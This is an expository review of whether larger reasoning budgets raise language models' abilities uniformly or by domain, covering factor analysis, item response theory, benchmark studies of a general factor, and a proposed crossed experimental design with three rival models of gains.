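# Does longer reasoning make AI models better at everything, or only in some domains? Testing gains for a general factor

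## What the question means and the measuring tools it needs

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to produce text, such as an answer, a proof or working software. Many current models can also work on a problem before answering it, by writing out intermediate steps, using tools such as web search, or making several attempts. Test-time reasoning is the computation a model uses in this way after training, and the reasoning budget is the amount a user or tester allows. Larger budgets tend to raise scores in mathematics, science and programming. It is much less settled whether they raise all abilities together or some far more than others, and whether a model's dangerous abilities and its safety change along with its other abilities.

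The evidence comes mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models on four of them, changing only how hard each model was to think. AIME 2026 consists of 30 competition problems in mathematics, and GPQA Diamond of 198 graduate-level science questions. In Terminal-Bench a model works as an agent, giving commands to a computer over many steps to finish each of 89 tasks. In SWE-Bench Pro it makes changes to real software projects. Sun and colleagues used 44 of those tasks, and in a corrected version they removed the project history, where an agent could look up the official fix. Their scores for three OpenAI models of the GPT-5.6 generation, in per cent, were:

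| Model and thinking level | AIME | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| luna, low | 75.7 | 81.8 | 49.4 | 47.7 |
| luna, extra-high | 96.7 | 90.0 | 70.8 | 56.8 |
| terra, low | 89.7 | 86.1 | 65.2 | 50.0 |
| sol, low | 96.7 | 91.0 | 76.4 | 59.1 |

With the extra reasoning, luna gained 21 points in mathematics, 8 in science, 21 on the terminal tasks and 9 in software. One explanation is that longer reasoning improved something general in luna, which raised all four scores. Another is that it helped each kind of work in a different way, for example by letting luna catch algebra mistakes and run more tests on a program, and that the four gains are mostly unrelated. One model's scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

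### Budgets and gains

Researchers use "budget" to mean a thinking level, a total number of tokens or a number of attempts. A thinking level is a setting such as low, medium or high, which vendors implement in different ways. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow a keyword in their instructions, Qwen3 enforces a limit by interrupting the reasoning, and the makers of Kimi K3 penalised the model during training for exceeding an allowance. "High" may therefore not mean the same thing for models from different vendors. *TaxoBench* (2026), a test of research agents, reports that the lowest setting does not always switch reasoning off.

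Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write, so a token total measures the work a model does, whatever the vendor calls the setting. A lower reasoning level can lead to a higher total. On agentic tasks that luna solved at every level, it made an average of 21.5 calls with reasoning set to "none" and 5.4 at "low". It made up for the missing reasoning by taking more steps, and the tasks cost 4.58 times as much as at "low".

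Extra attempts are a different kind of help. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. The model is no better at the task than before. It has had more draws, and somebody still has to recognise the right answer. (Sun and colleagues gave each AIME problem ten attempts, but the percentages in the table average over them, so they contain no such lift.)

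A gain is the change in one model's score when a tester raises only its reasoning budget. Gains can be negative. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data work in large organisations, the GPT-6 and Claude models scored higher with each increase in reasoning effort, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 18.3 at low effort to 26.9 at medium, then fell to 26.2 at high. A gain is also a net figure. When the model Inkling moved from low to medium effort on GPQA, it solved 16 more questions overall but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low.

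### Factors and loadings

Two tests correlate when models that do well on one also tend to do well on the other. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. At the low setting in the table, sol beats terra and terra beats luna on all four benchmarks, so every pair of tests correlates positively. The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in human test results in 1904 and proposed a general factor, a single unobserved quantity that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests. Three models from one firm are weak evidence of such a factor, but *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

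Factor analysis is the method for estimating quantities of this kind. Once the analyst has put all tests on the same scale, a simple version gives the score of model *i* on test *j* as

score*ᵢⱼ* = λ*ⱼ* g*ᵢ* + δ*ⱼ* d*ᵢ* + e*ᵢⱼ*

Here g is the general factor, and d is a domain factor, an unobserved quantity that accounts for correlation among tests of one subject or kind that g does not explain. The remainder e is variation due to chance and to features specific to the test. The coefficients λ and δ are loadings, which measure how much the test score changes when each factor changes.

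If only the general factor connects two tests, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings on it. If two coding benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, the general factor accounts for a correlation of 0.72. If the observed correlation is 0.85, something else must explain the remaining 0.13, and a coding factor is the obvious candidate. Correlations can also be much lower than a strong general factor would predict. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, in which models write short programs, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, though its rule allowed correlations calculated from as few as five models.

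Many studies use principal component analysis instead. It finds the weighted sum of the observed scores that captures the most total variance. Factor analysis, by contrast, separates the variance that tests share from the variance unique to each test. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, says that principal component analysis is in effect a factor model with the error term set to zero, so a benchmark's formatting quirks end up in the estimate of ability.

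### Ability, difficulty and the logit

Item response theory (IRT) works with single questions, where factor analysis usually takes whole-test scores. It estimates a test-taker's ability together with the difficulty of each question. In its two-parameter model,

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

The symbol θ denotes the test-taker's ability. The difficulty b is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering the question correctly. The discrimination a, which is always positive, measures how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger test-takers. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

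A model with ability θ = 0 has a probability of σ(−1.5), about 18 per cent, of correctly answering a question with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 1. If a larger budget raises θ to 0.8, the probability becomes σ(−0.3), about 43 per cent, a gain of 24 points. On an easy question with the same discrimination and b = −2, the same increase in θ raises the probability from 95.3 to 98.5 per cent, a gain of only 3 points. Equal gains in ability can therefore produce very different gains in percentage points, depending on the question's difficulty.

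The logit removes this distortion. It is the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), and in the two-parameter model it equals a(θ − b). Both questions in the example therefore show the same gain, 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 logits. Where a = 1, a one-unit rise in ability raises success by one logit, which is why researchers also state IRT abilities in logits. As a rough approximation, we can treat each benchmark percentage as a single probability. Luna's 21-point gains on AIME and Terminal-Bench then become about 2.2 and 0.9 logits, and its gains on GPQA and corrected SWE-Bench Pro become about 0.7 and 0.4.

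*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes two other versions of the model. The one-parameter form gives all questions the same discrimination, while the three-parameter form adds a floor for lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a floor of 25 per cent would raise the 18 per cent in the example to 39 per cent. The one-parameter form looks too simple for language models, because *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark it examined.

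IRT suits the study of thinking budgets because one model at two thinking levels can count as two test-takers. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) did this for 52 combinations of model and thinking level on a benchmark of 820 problems, using a variant of the two-parameter IRT model that allows partial credit. Several AI models gained between 0.6 and 0.9 logits from the low to the high thinking level. An IRT model with a single ability, θ, estimates only one overall gain, so it cannot show whether that gain is general. Testing this requires separate ability scores for separate domains. The research group Epoch AI publishes such scores for software engineering and mathematics, alongside a general capability index that combines 41 benchmarks.

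### Differences among models and gains within one

A factor found by comparing different models describes how those models differ. It may not describe what changes within one model when that model reasons longer, and answering the question requires distinguishing the two.

Similarly, a pattern among people does not by itself show how one person changes. Tall adults weigh more than short ones on average, yet an adult who gains weight does not grow taller. In a growing child, height and weight do rise together, as von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020) point out in *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*. The relation can even reverse. Von Oertzen and colleagues expect fast typists to be more accurate than slow ones, but they expect a typist who hurries to make more mistakes. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* classes inferences from one level to the other under Simpson's paradox, in which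 a trend in a whole population can disappear or reverse within its parts. It names intelligence research among the fields where psychologists make this inference.

*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) directly compares the correlations between cognitive tasks across people with those across each person's own days. In the study, 101 young adults performed nine tasks of memory and perceptual speed on about 100 days each. One of the study's measures reaches 3 when all nine tasks load equally on the leading dimension. It was 2.93 for differences between people and 2.08 within persons, and the within-person value fell to 1.06 after the researchers removed slow trends such as improvement with practice. For almost all the tasks, equations built on differences between people then predicted a person's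 daily ups and downs no better than that person's own average did.

The differences between a person's good and bad days are small and accidental, though, while giving a model a larger reasoning budget is a deliberate change. A larger budget may be closer to practice, and the general factor was stronger when the data still included practice effects. The human result is therefore a reason to test the assumption for language models, but only weak evidence that it fails.

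A more specific reason for doubt is that the general factor among language models may reflect properties that don't change when a model thinks for longer. Kearns argues that the factor is largely a proxy for model size, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that it tracks release date among recent models. Zhu's data also mix differences between models with differences between effort settings, because the same model can appear in several rows at different settings.

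In the scores from Sun and colleagues, Luna at extra-high comes close to sol at low on all four benchmarks. Sol is a stronger model of the same family, so this is what one would expect if a larger reasoning budget had raised the general factor itself. Between low and extra-high, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 72.3 to 97.3 per cent on AIME but fell from 56.8 to 50.0 per cent on corrected SWE-Bench Pro, though that fall amounts to three tasks out of 44 and could easily be chance. Three accounts of a gain therefore remain open. A larger budget may raise the general factor (the common-shift model), raise one shared factor with different loadings (the shared-gain model), or raise each domain more or less on its own (the separate-gains model).

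### Ability to do harm, disposition to behave safely, and risk

A dangerous-capability score measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as attack a computer network. A safety score measures how a model behaves, including whether it refuses harmful requests, answers truthfully or resists manipulation. A model may be able to write an attack but reliably refuse to, or it may try to comply with the request but lack the skill.

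Ability and tendency are easy to confuse because the same mathematics can measure both. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fits the two-parameter model with safe responses in place of correct answers, so its θ measures a tendency to respond safely, and a high value is not evidence of competence. Each can also affect the other's score. Sun and colleagues counted a refusal on GPQA as a wrong answer, which is reasonable for a buyer comparing products. On a test of dangerous biology, the same rule would make a model look less able if it refused more often at a high reasoning budget.

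Whether gains are general matters for risk because testing at full budget is expensive. Sun and colleagues left out the top setting of the OpenAI and Anthropic models because of the price. If gains are general, a developer can run a few cheap tests at every budget and use them to estimate how much results on other tests have changed, including tests of dangerous abilities that are slow to run or need specialists. If gains are not general, the developer faces uneven risk, meaning risk that rises faster in one domain than the model's general ability would suggest. Suppose a model completes 20 per cent of the tasks in a cyber-attack test at a low budget, and its results in mathematics and coding suggest a gain of 0.4 logits. The forecast for the cyber-attack test at full budget is then 27 per cent. If longer reasoning actually adds 1.5 logits in cyber attack, the model would complete 53 per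 cent, and a developer who raised the budget only for the mathematics and coding tests would not see this.

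## The general factor found when different models are compared

Longer reasoning can raise a general factor only if language models have one. Since 2023, researchers have looked for one by applying factor analysis and related methods to the scores of many models. Most find one dominant factor, but they disagree about how much it explains, whether it is weakening, and whether it is an ability at all.

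### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023. Their 27 tasks came from HELM, which includes question answering, summarising, reasoning and plain text prediction. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Three factors described the scores best, together explaining 82 per cent of the variance. The researchers named them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. With so few models the fit was poor, and an index that should reach at least 0.90 came to 0.70. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, sorted the tasks into almost the same three groups.

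The three factors could still share a general factor, because they were themselves correlated. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, and reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. The product rule for loadings applies to factors as well as tests, so a single general factor with loadings of 1.0 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling would reproduce all three correlations. This fit does not prove that a general factor exists, because it is easy to match three correlations when there are three loadings to choose.

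The study also gives an early reason to doubt that changing a model moves all its abilities together. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). OpenAI's GPT-3-davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-003 have the same number of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The tuned model scores 3.6 units higher on reasoning but only 0.5 higher on comprehension and 0.3 higher on language modelling, where a unit is roughly one standard deviation among the 29 models. Tuning happens during training, however, and a larger reasoning budget may have different effects.

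In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a simpler pattern in a much larger sample. They started from 3,862 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and kept 591 after removing those that largely duplicated others. The mean correlation between the twelve tests was 0.73. According to Kearns, they first tried to sort the tests into abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing, but this produced no acceptable statistical model. A model with a general factor behind all twelve tests and a smaller factor for reading, writing and knowledge of particular subjects did fit. The tests' average loading on the general factor was 0.81. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance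 that the factor explains, so the often-quoted figure of 66 per cent comes from squaring 0.81.

Ilić and Gignac were cautious about calling this factor intelligence. According to David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, they preferred to call it general achievement, because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they found little sign of fluid reasoning.

### Newer models and harder tests

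The 156 models that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed in 2026 took harder tests, with scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. To decide how many factors to keep, the researchers used parallel analysis, which compares the real scores with random numbers arranged in a table of the same shape. A factor survives only if it is stronger than the random numbers would produce. One factor survived, and it explained 75 per cent of the total variance. Its loadings were:

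| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Variance the factor leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 0.94 | 11% |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 0.93 | 14% |
| SciCode | programming for scientific research | 0.92 | 15% |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | 0.88 | 23% |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 0.87 | 24% |
| IFBench | following precise instructions | 0.86 | 26% |
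| Terminal-Bench | agent tasks on a command line | 0.83 | 30% |
| MMLU-Pro | broad academic knowledge | 0.83 | 32% |
| τ-Bench | conversations in which an agent uses tools | 0.82 | 33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many disciplines | 0.77 | 41% |

Multiplying their loadings gives an implied correlation of 0.87 between GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, though one tests science and the other tests programming. The general factor leaves about a third of the variance in each agent benchmark unexplained. Chance and the details of each test account for some of that remainder, but domain factors too weak to pass the parallel analysis could also contribute.

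A general factor depends on which tests are included. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a set of adapted neuropsychological tests. The combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. The correlation with that average was only 0.09 for one component, the image version of Raven's matrices, a puzzle in which the model must complete a visual pattern. Ten models are too few to put much trust in either correlation, but a battery with many such puzzles might well yield a second factor.

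Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between each pair of benchmarks, using the models they share. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So benchmarks on the same subject are only somewhat more correlated than benchmarks on different subjects.

These figures probably overstate how well the benchmarks agree about models of the same generation. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and the range of release dates strongly affects the results. Epoch's data for one test of long software tasks run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. A benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024 is more likely to rank them differently from other benchmarks.

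The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this agreement into a single scale. When the same models take two benchmarks, their scores show which benchmark is harder, and a chain of such overlaps connects old benchmarks with new ones. Models that do well on harder benchmarks get a higher index. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks, though the lowest is 0.46, and some correlation is inevitable because the index is calculated from those benchmarks. A scale of this kind also assumes a single dimension, as Zhu observes of a similar scale that covers 179 models. The index's usefulness is therefore weaker evidence for a general factor than an analysis that could have found several factors.

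Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports an analysis of that freer kind, using principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The benchmarks that dominate the first component have positive weights and include mathematics, science, coding and games. This component captured about half the variance, well below 75 per cent. A likely reason is the wider mix of tests, which included video, spatial puzzles and operating a computer through its screen. Epoch also had to estimate missing scores from similar models.

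The second component, which was only borderline statistically significant, gives positive weight to agentic tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weight to vision tests and the hardest mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. So the clearest departure from a single dimension separates models by company, as we would expect if Anthropic put more of its effort into agents than into advanced mathematics.

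### Whether reasoning models weakened the factor

Krakauer argues that the general factor has already passed its peak. His data cover 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, though far fewer have scores on every test in a given analysis. For four older benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programs), he ran a separate principal component analysis in each of four periods:

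| Period | Models | Mean correlation | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 every laboratory followed the same approach of larger models and more data, so all abilities rose together. Later the laboratories began to specialise, and some models used computation for chains of reasoning while others relied on what they had learned in training. If he is right, test-time reasoning creates differences between models that the old general factor does not capture, which would be evidence against the common-shift model.

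However, the last row does not support that conclusion. Krakauer checks his other results by shuffling the scores on each test separately, which destroys any real relation between tests, and repeating the analysis. With seven models and four tests, the first component of the shuffled scores reaches 64 per cent about one time in twenty. With four models it would do so more often. A share of 64 per cent is therefore equally compatible with no general factor and with an unchanged one. Krakauer says that he cannot apply this check to four models and that the result is descriptive.

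Reasoning models also came too late to have caused the drop. The share had already fallen from 92 to 80 per cent by September 2024, before models like o1 appeared. With GPQA Diamond added as a fifth test, it fell from 92 to 77 per cent over the same two periods. Specialisation may have caused the drop.

Saturation is a more mundane possible explanation. As the best models approach full marks on a test, their scores bunch together, and less variation in scores lowers the correlation between tests. By a standard formula from psychology, a correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.72 if the spread of scores on one of the tests halves, and to 0.46 if it falls to a quarter, even though the underlying relation has not changed. The means in the table fell from 0.90 to 0.73 to 0.43. Saturation alone could produce a fall of that size, but Krakauer does not report how far the spread narrowed in each period, so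 we can't tell whether it did.

After removing the first component, the general factor, from the five tests, Krakauer finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with a mean of −0.24. He concludes that models gain on some abilities at the expense of others, but the negative correlations are mostly a result of the arithmetic. If five tests contribute equally to a component, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero once it is removed, so a high value on one test forces lower values elsewhere. The expected mean correlation is −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The tests that still correlate positively are more informative. MATH pairs with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K with HumanEval, which may reflect one domain factor for hard reasoning and another for routine step-by-step work.

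Krakauer's most useful result for the general factor is that it remains after a correction for release date. Later models are better at nearly everything, and release date alone explains between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance on each of the five tests. When Krakauer subtracts a straight-line time trend from every test, the first component still explains 77 per cent of the variance among 19 models, down from 90, and it easily passes the shuffling test. So models that score above the trend for their release date on one test tend to do so on the others. The one-factor result for 156 models also supports a general factor, since many of the tests in it are recent and hard enough to separate reasoning models from one another.

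### How much of the factor is model size

A model's size, as well as its date, could explain the factor. Kearns argues this from the scores of 4,395 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that range from logical deduction to detecting sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. The 75 per cent that Haznitrama and colleagues found is a share of all the variance, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The number of parameters explained 47 per cent of the variance between models on Kearns's factor. The link was weaker among the 591 models that Ilić and Gignac studied. Kearns reports that size explained 25 per cent of the variance in their general factor, while Zhu gives a correlation of about 0.6, which would mean 36 per cent.

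Kearns therefore built what he calls a structured capabilities model. An ordinary factor analysis estimates a model's abilities from its test scores alone. Here each ability has a part that size predicts and a part that it does not:

ability *k* of model *i* = *wₖ* ln(*nᵢ*) + remainder

where *n* is the number of parameters and *wₖ* measures how strongly that ability grows with size. Kearns also changes the scale of the scores. If *B* is the proportion of correct answers and *c* the proportion that guessing would achieve, he analyses ln((*B* − *c*)/(1 − *B*)), a logit with an allowance for lucky guesses. A score of 70 per cent on four-option questions becomes ln(0.45/0.30), or about 0.4.

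With both changes, the dominant factor disappears. Three factors account for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. One is strongest in simple counting and parsing, another in tasks that depend on understanding meaning, such as spotting sarcasm, and the third in keeping track of many steps. This third factor appears mostly in the largest models. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by model size.

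Kearns's own comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. He also fitted a version that uses the logit scale but has no term for size, and its factors divided the variance almost identically, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The change of scale therefore broke up the dominant factor, and accounting for size made hardly any difference. The shares also depend on how the factors are rotated, because rotation moves variance between factors without changing the fit. Kearns's factors may also be correlated, as Burnell's were, in which case a general factor could still underlie them.

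A simpler calculation in the same thesis is more informative. Before any factor analysis, the mean rank correlation between the 19 groups of questions was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted what model size predicts for each group. Model size therefore explains part of the agreement among tests, but much of it remains.

Larger models may do better on everything because size gives them more of some general ability, which would make size a cause of that ability rather than a stand-in for it. Kearns's equation, which puts size before the abilities, fits this reading well. If size is one of several things that raise general ability, longer reasoning could be another, but no reasoning budget could raise a general factor that was nothing but size.

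### One dimension or four

An extension of Epoch's index, completed in August 2026, allows each test-taker four abilities instead of one. It is an IRT model in which the abilities add up. For a benchmark with guessing floor *c*, difficulty *b* and four loadings *a*, the expected score is

*c* + (1 − *c*) σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *b*)

A model that is weak in one ability can make up for it with another if the benchmark loads on both. The four dimensions found were abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests.

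Only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, or about six scores for each test-taker. With so few scores, several arrangements of abilities and loadings explained the data equally well, and repeated runs of the program produced two different sets of dimensions. The analysts then added two assumptions, known in Bayesian statistics as priors. The test-takers included groups of people as well as models, and one prior required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything. The other made it more likely that each new release in a model family would be rated above its predecessor. With both priors, all ten runs found the same four dimensions, although four of the runs placed some older models and the human groups differently on the agentic dimension. A version with three dimensions did not reach a stable solution even with both priors.

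The names and contents of the four dimensions therefore partly depend on the priors, but the case for having more than one dimension depends on them much less. On a measure of how well a model predicts scores it was not fitted to, the final version outperformed the one-dimensional index by about 1,000 units, with a standard error of 33. Removing both priors reduced that advantage by only about 107 units.

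Including human test-takers complicates the comparison. Most people find visual puzzles easy and graduate science nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can describe both. Some of the advantage of using four dimensions must come from this contrast, and the published comparison does not separate that part from the part due to differences among the models. The result is good evidence that one number cannot describe people and models together, but weaker evidence about how many factors distinguish language models from one another.

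### Why a general factor appears

A factor summarizes correlations, and different mechanisms can produce the same correlations. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and progress on one does nothing for another, but developers fund progress on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

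AI's history includes both narrow and general systems. DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would make little sense if improvement in one field spread freely to the rest. Epoch concedes that even this spending is not decisive evidence, because training on narrow tasks may generalise well and developers may buy the material for that reason. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. If scores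 on it still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence for over a century. Spearman thought of the general factor as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that scores would correlate without any such energy if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests shared some of them. Krakauer applies the distinction to language models, which all learn from overlapping collections of internet text and mostly share one basic design. Thomson's account fits them at least as well as it fits people. Models do better on nearly every benchmark when they read the question correctly, follow the required format and keep track of a long argument, but none of these abilities amounts to general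 intelligence.

The explanations imply different patterns of gains from longer reasoning. If there is one deep ability and a larger reasoning budget raises it, gains should appear on all tests, roughly in proportion to their loadings on the general factor. On Thomson's account, gains should be largest on tests that depend on the particular skills that extra reasoning helps, such as checking one's work. In the contingent world, the correlations among models come from what developers do before release, and raising a finished model's budget involves no such work. There would then be no particular reason to expect gains on different tests to be correlated, except where developers had trained the model to reason well in several domains.

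### What the comparisons leave out

The studies of different models cannot show which of these possibilities is correct, because most of them did not vary the reasoning budget. The leaderboard software behind Kearns's data took whichever option letter a model rated most probable as its answer, so the models wrote out no reasoning. Where scores at several thinking levels exist, analysts have often merged them. Epoch AI kept each model's best score on each benchmark across its reasoning settings, and the Epoch Capabilities Index has one value for each model. The four-dimensional extension treats every thinking level as a separate test-taker, but its priors tie each level to the model's base release.

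Epoch's rule of keeping the best score makes sense for ranking models by what they can do, but it removes the differences between effort settings that a study of gains needs to measure. It can also combine scores that no single setting produced. In the scores from Sun and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 did better on AIME at extra-high effort but better on corrected SWE-Bench Pro at low effort, and Epoch's rule would keep both of the better results.

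## Setting up the test: three rival accounts of a gain

To find out whether gains are general, researchers need to compare scores that differ only in reasoning budget. This requires a fully crossed design, in which every model answers every question at every budget. If researchers ran strong models only at high budgets and weak models only at low ones, they could not separate the effect of the budget from the differences between the models.

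### Models, questions and budgets

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, ran a small test of this kind. They gave four open models 2,017 questions at seven token limits, doubling from 64 to 4,096, and collected 56,476 answers. The ranking of the models changed with the limit. On school arithmetic, LLaMA-3.3 70B led at 256 tokens with 62 per cent correct, against 49 per cent for GPT-OSS 20B, but at 4,096 tokens GPT-OSS led with 95 per cent. These reversals show that some models gain more than others, which is consistent with all three accounts.

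The study cannot distinguish between the accounts, partly because two of its three tests are in mathematics and only one, GPQA Diamond, is in science. If the gain on GPQA Diamond differs from the gains in mathematics, the cause could be the subject or some peculiarity of that test. Each domain therefore needs several tests, preferably at least three, because two tests have only one correlation between them, which is not enough to estimate two loadings.

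Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, covered more kinds of work: competition mathematics, programming, tasks in simulated apps, and terminal tasks. They allowed five models one, two or four times the output of a single attempt, but they did not test every combination. Only two of the models had room for a procedure in which the model criticises and then revises its answer. Two models that failed all 30 terminal tasks never received a larger budget there, which saved money but left it unknown whether they would have solved any with more output. Yang and colleagues point out that their domains also differ in more than subject. For example, models could try their code on examples in the programming tasks but got no feedback on the mathematics problems.

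Both studies ran each combination only once. Patel and colleagues ran each combination in GIM five times and found that an ability estimate from one run typically differed from the five-run average by 0.05 logits, and by more than 0.16 in one case out of twenty. Those estimates used 820 problems. With a quarter as many problems in each domain, the error would roughly double. A gain is the difference between two estimates, so its error would be about 40 per cent larger again. One gain in twenty would then be wrong by more than about 0.45 logits, while the larger gains in GIM were only 0.6 to 0.9. Averaging five runs would reduce the 0.45 to about 0.2.

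Budgets should rise by a constant multiple, for example 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. An extra 4,000 tokens can make a large difference to a model that had 4,000 before, but will hardly matter to one that had 64,000. Effort settings are a poor substitute for token budgets, because nobody outside the vendor knows how far apart they are. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 5 at every effort setting on forced-choice questions. The model never reasoned before answering at the two lowest settings, and reasoned on only about a fifth of the prompts at the highest. A tester who counted the two lowest settings as different budgets would record a gain of about zero even if longer reasoning helped.

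A token limit also sets only the maximum length of a model's reasoning. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) stresses that a language model's own behaviour determines how long it reasons. In the app tasks that Yang and colleagues used, the average cost of an attempt by GPT-OSS-120B fell from 1.5 cents to 0.3 cents when its token limit doubled, because most attempts broke down at an intermediate stage. Researchers should still compare scores by token limit, which they control, and record the tokens used as a check. Comparing scores by tokens used would introduce a bias, because models write more on harder questions.

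The test should also use the same kind of extra computation throughout. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes extending one line of reasoning from sampling several complete answers and choosing among them, and from searching over unfinished answers. These methods fail in different ways. If the low budget is a single answer and the high budget is a vote among ten, the gain partly reflects the effect of voting.

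A design that meets all these conditions is large but feasible. Twenty models, four domains, three tests of 100 questions in each domain, four budgets and five runs would require 480,000 answers.

### The three accounts as equations

Let θ*ᵢₖ* be the ability of language model *i* in domain *k*, in logits. When researchers compare different models at one budget, they can divide this ability into two parts:

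θ*ᵢₖ* = λ*ₖ* g*ᵢ* + d*ᵢₖ*

Here g*ᵢ* is the model's general factor and d*ᵢₖ* is its particular strength or weakness in domain *k*. The loading λ*ₖ* is the number of logits by which ability in domain *k* rises when the general factor rises by one unit. Gains are in logits, so the loadings must be too, rather than on the correlation scale that studies of whole benchmarks usually report.

A larger budget then changes θ*ᵢₖ* by an amount gain*ᵢₖ*. The common-shift model holds that

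gain*ᵢₖ* = λ*ₖ* δ*ᵢ*

where δ*ᵢ* is the size of the shift in model *i*. Some models may shift more than others, but each model's gains keep the proportions set by λ, the loadings that describe differences between models. In the shared-gain model,

gain*ᵢₖ* = γ*ₖ* δ*ᵢ*

where the loadings γ are not proportional to λ. A model that gains a lot in one domain still gains a lot in the others, relative to what is usual there, but some domains respond much more than their place in the general factor would suggest. The separate-gains model gives each domain its own shift:

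gain*ᵢₖ* = δ*ᵢₖ*

These shifts are largely independent of each other. One domain may gain more than another on average, but if a model improves unusually much in mathematics, that is no reason to expect an unusually large gain in biology.

The accounts differ in how much a developer must know to forecast a model's gains. If the common-shift model is right, the developer can use the gain in mathematics to forecast the gain in every other domain, with only the loadings from a comparison of models at one budget. The shared-gain model also allows such forecasts, but only after someone has estimated γ by testing other models at both budgets in all the domains. If the separate-gains model is right, the gain in mathematics doesn't improve the forecast, and the best forecast for an untested domain is the average gain of other models there.

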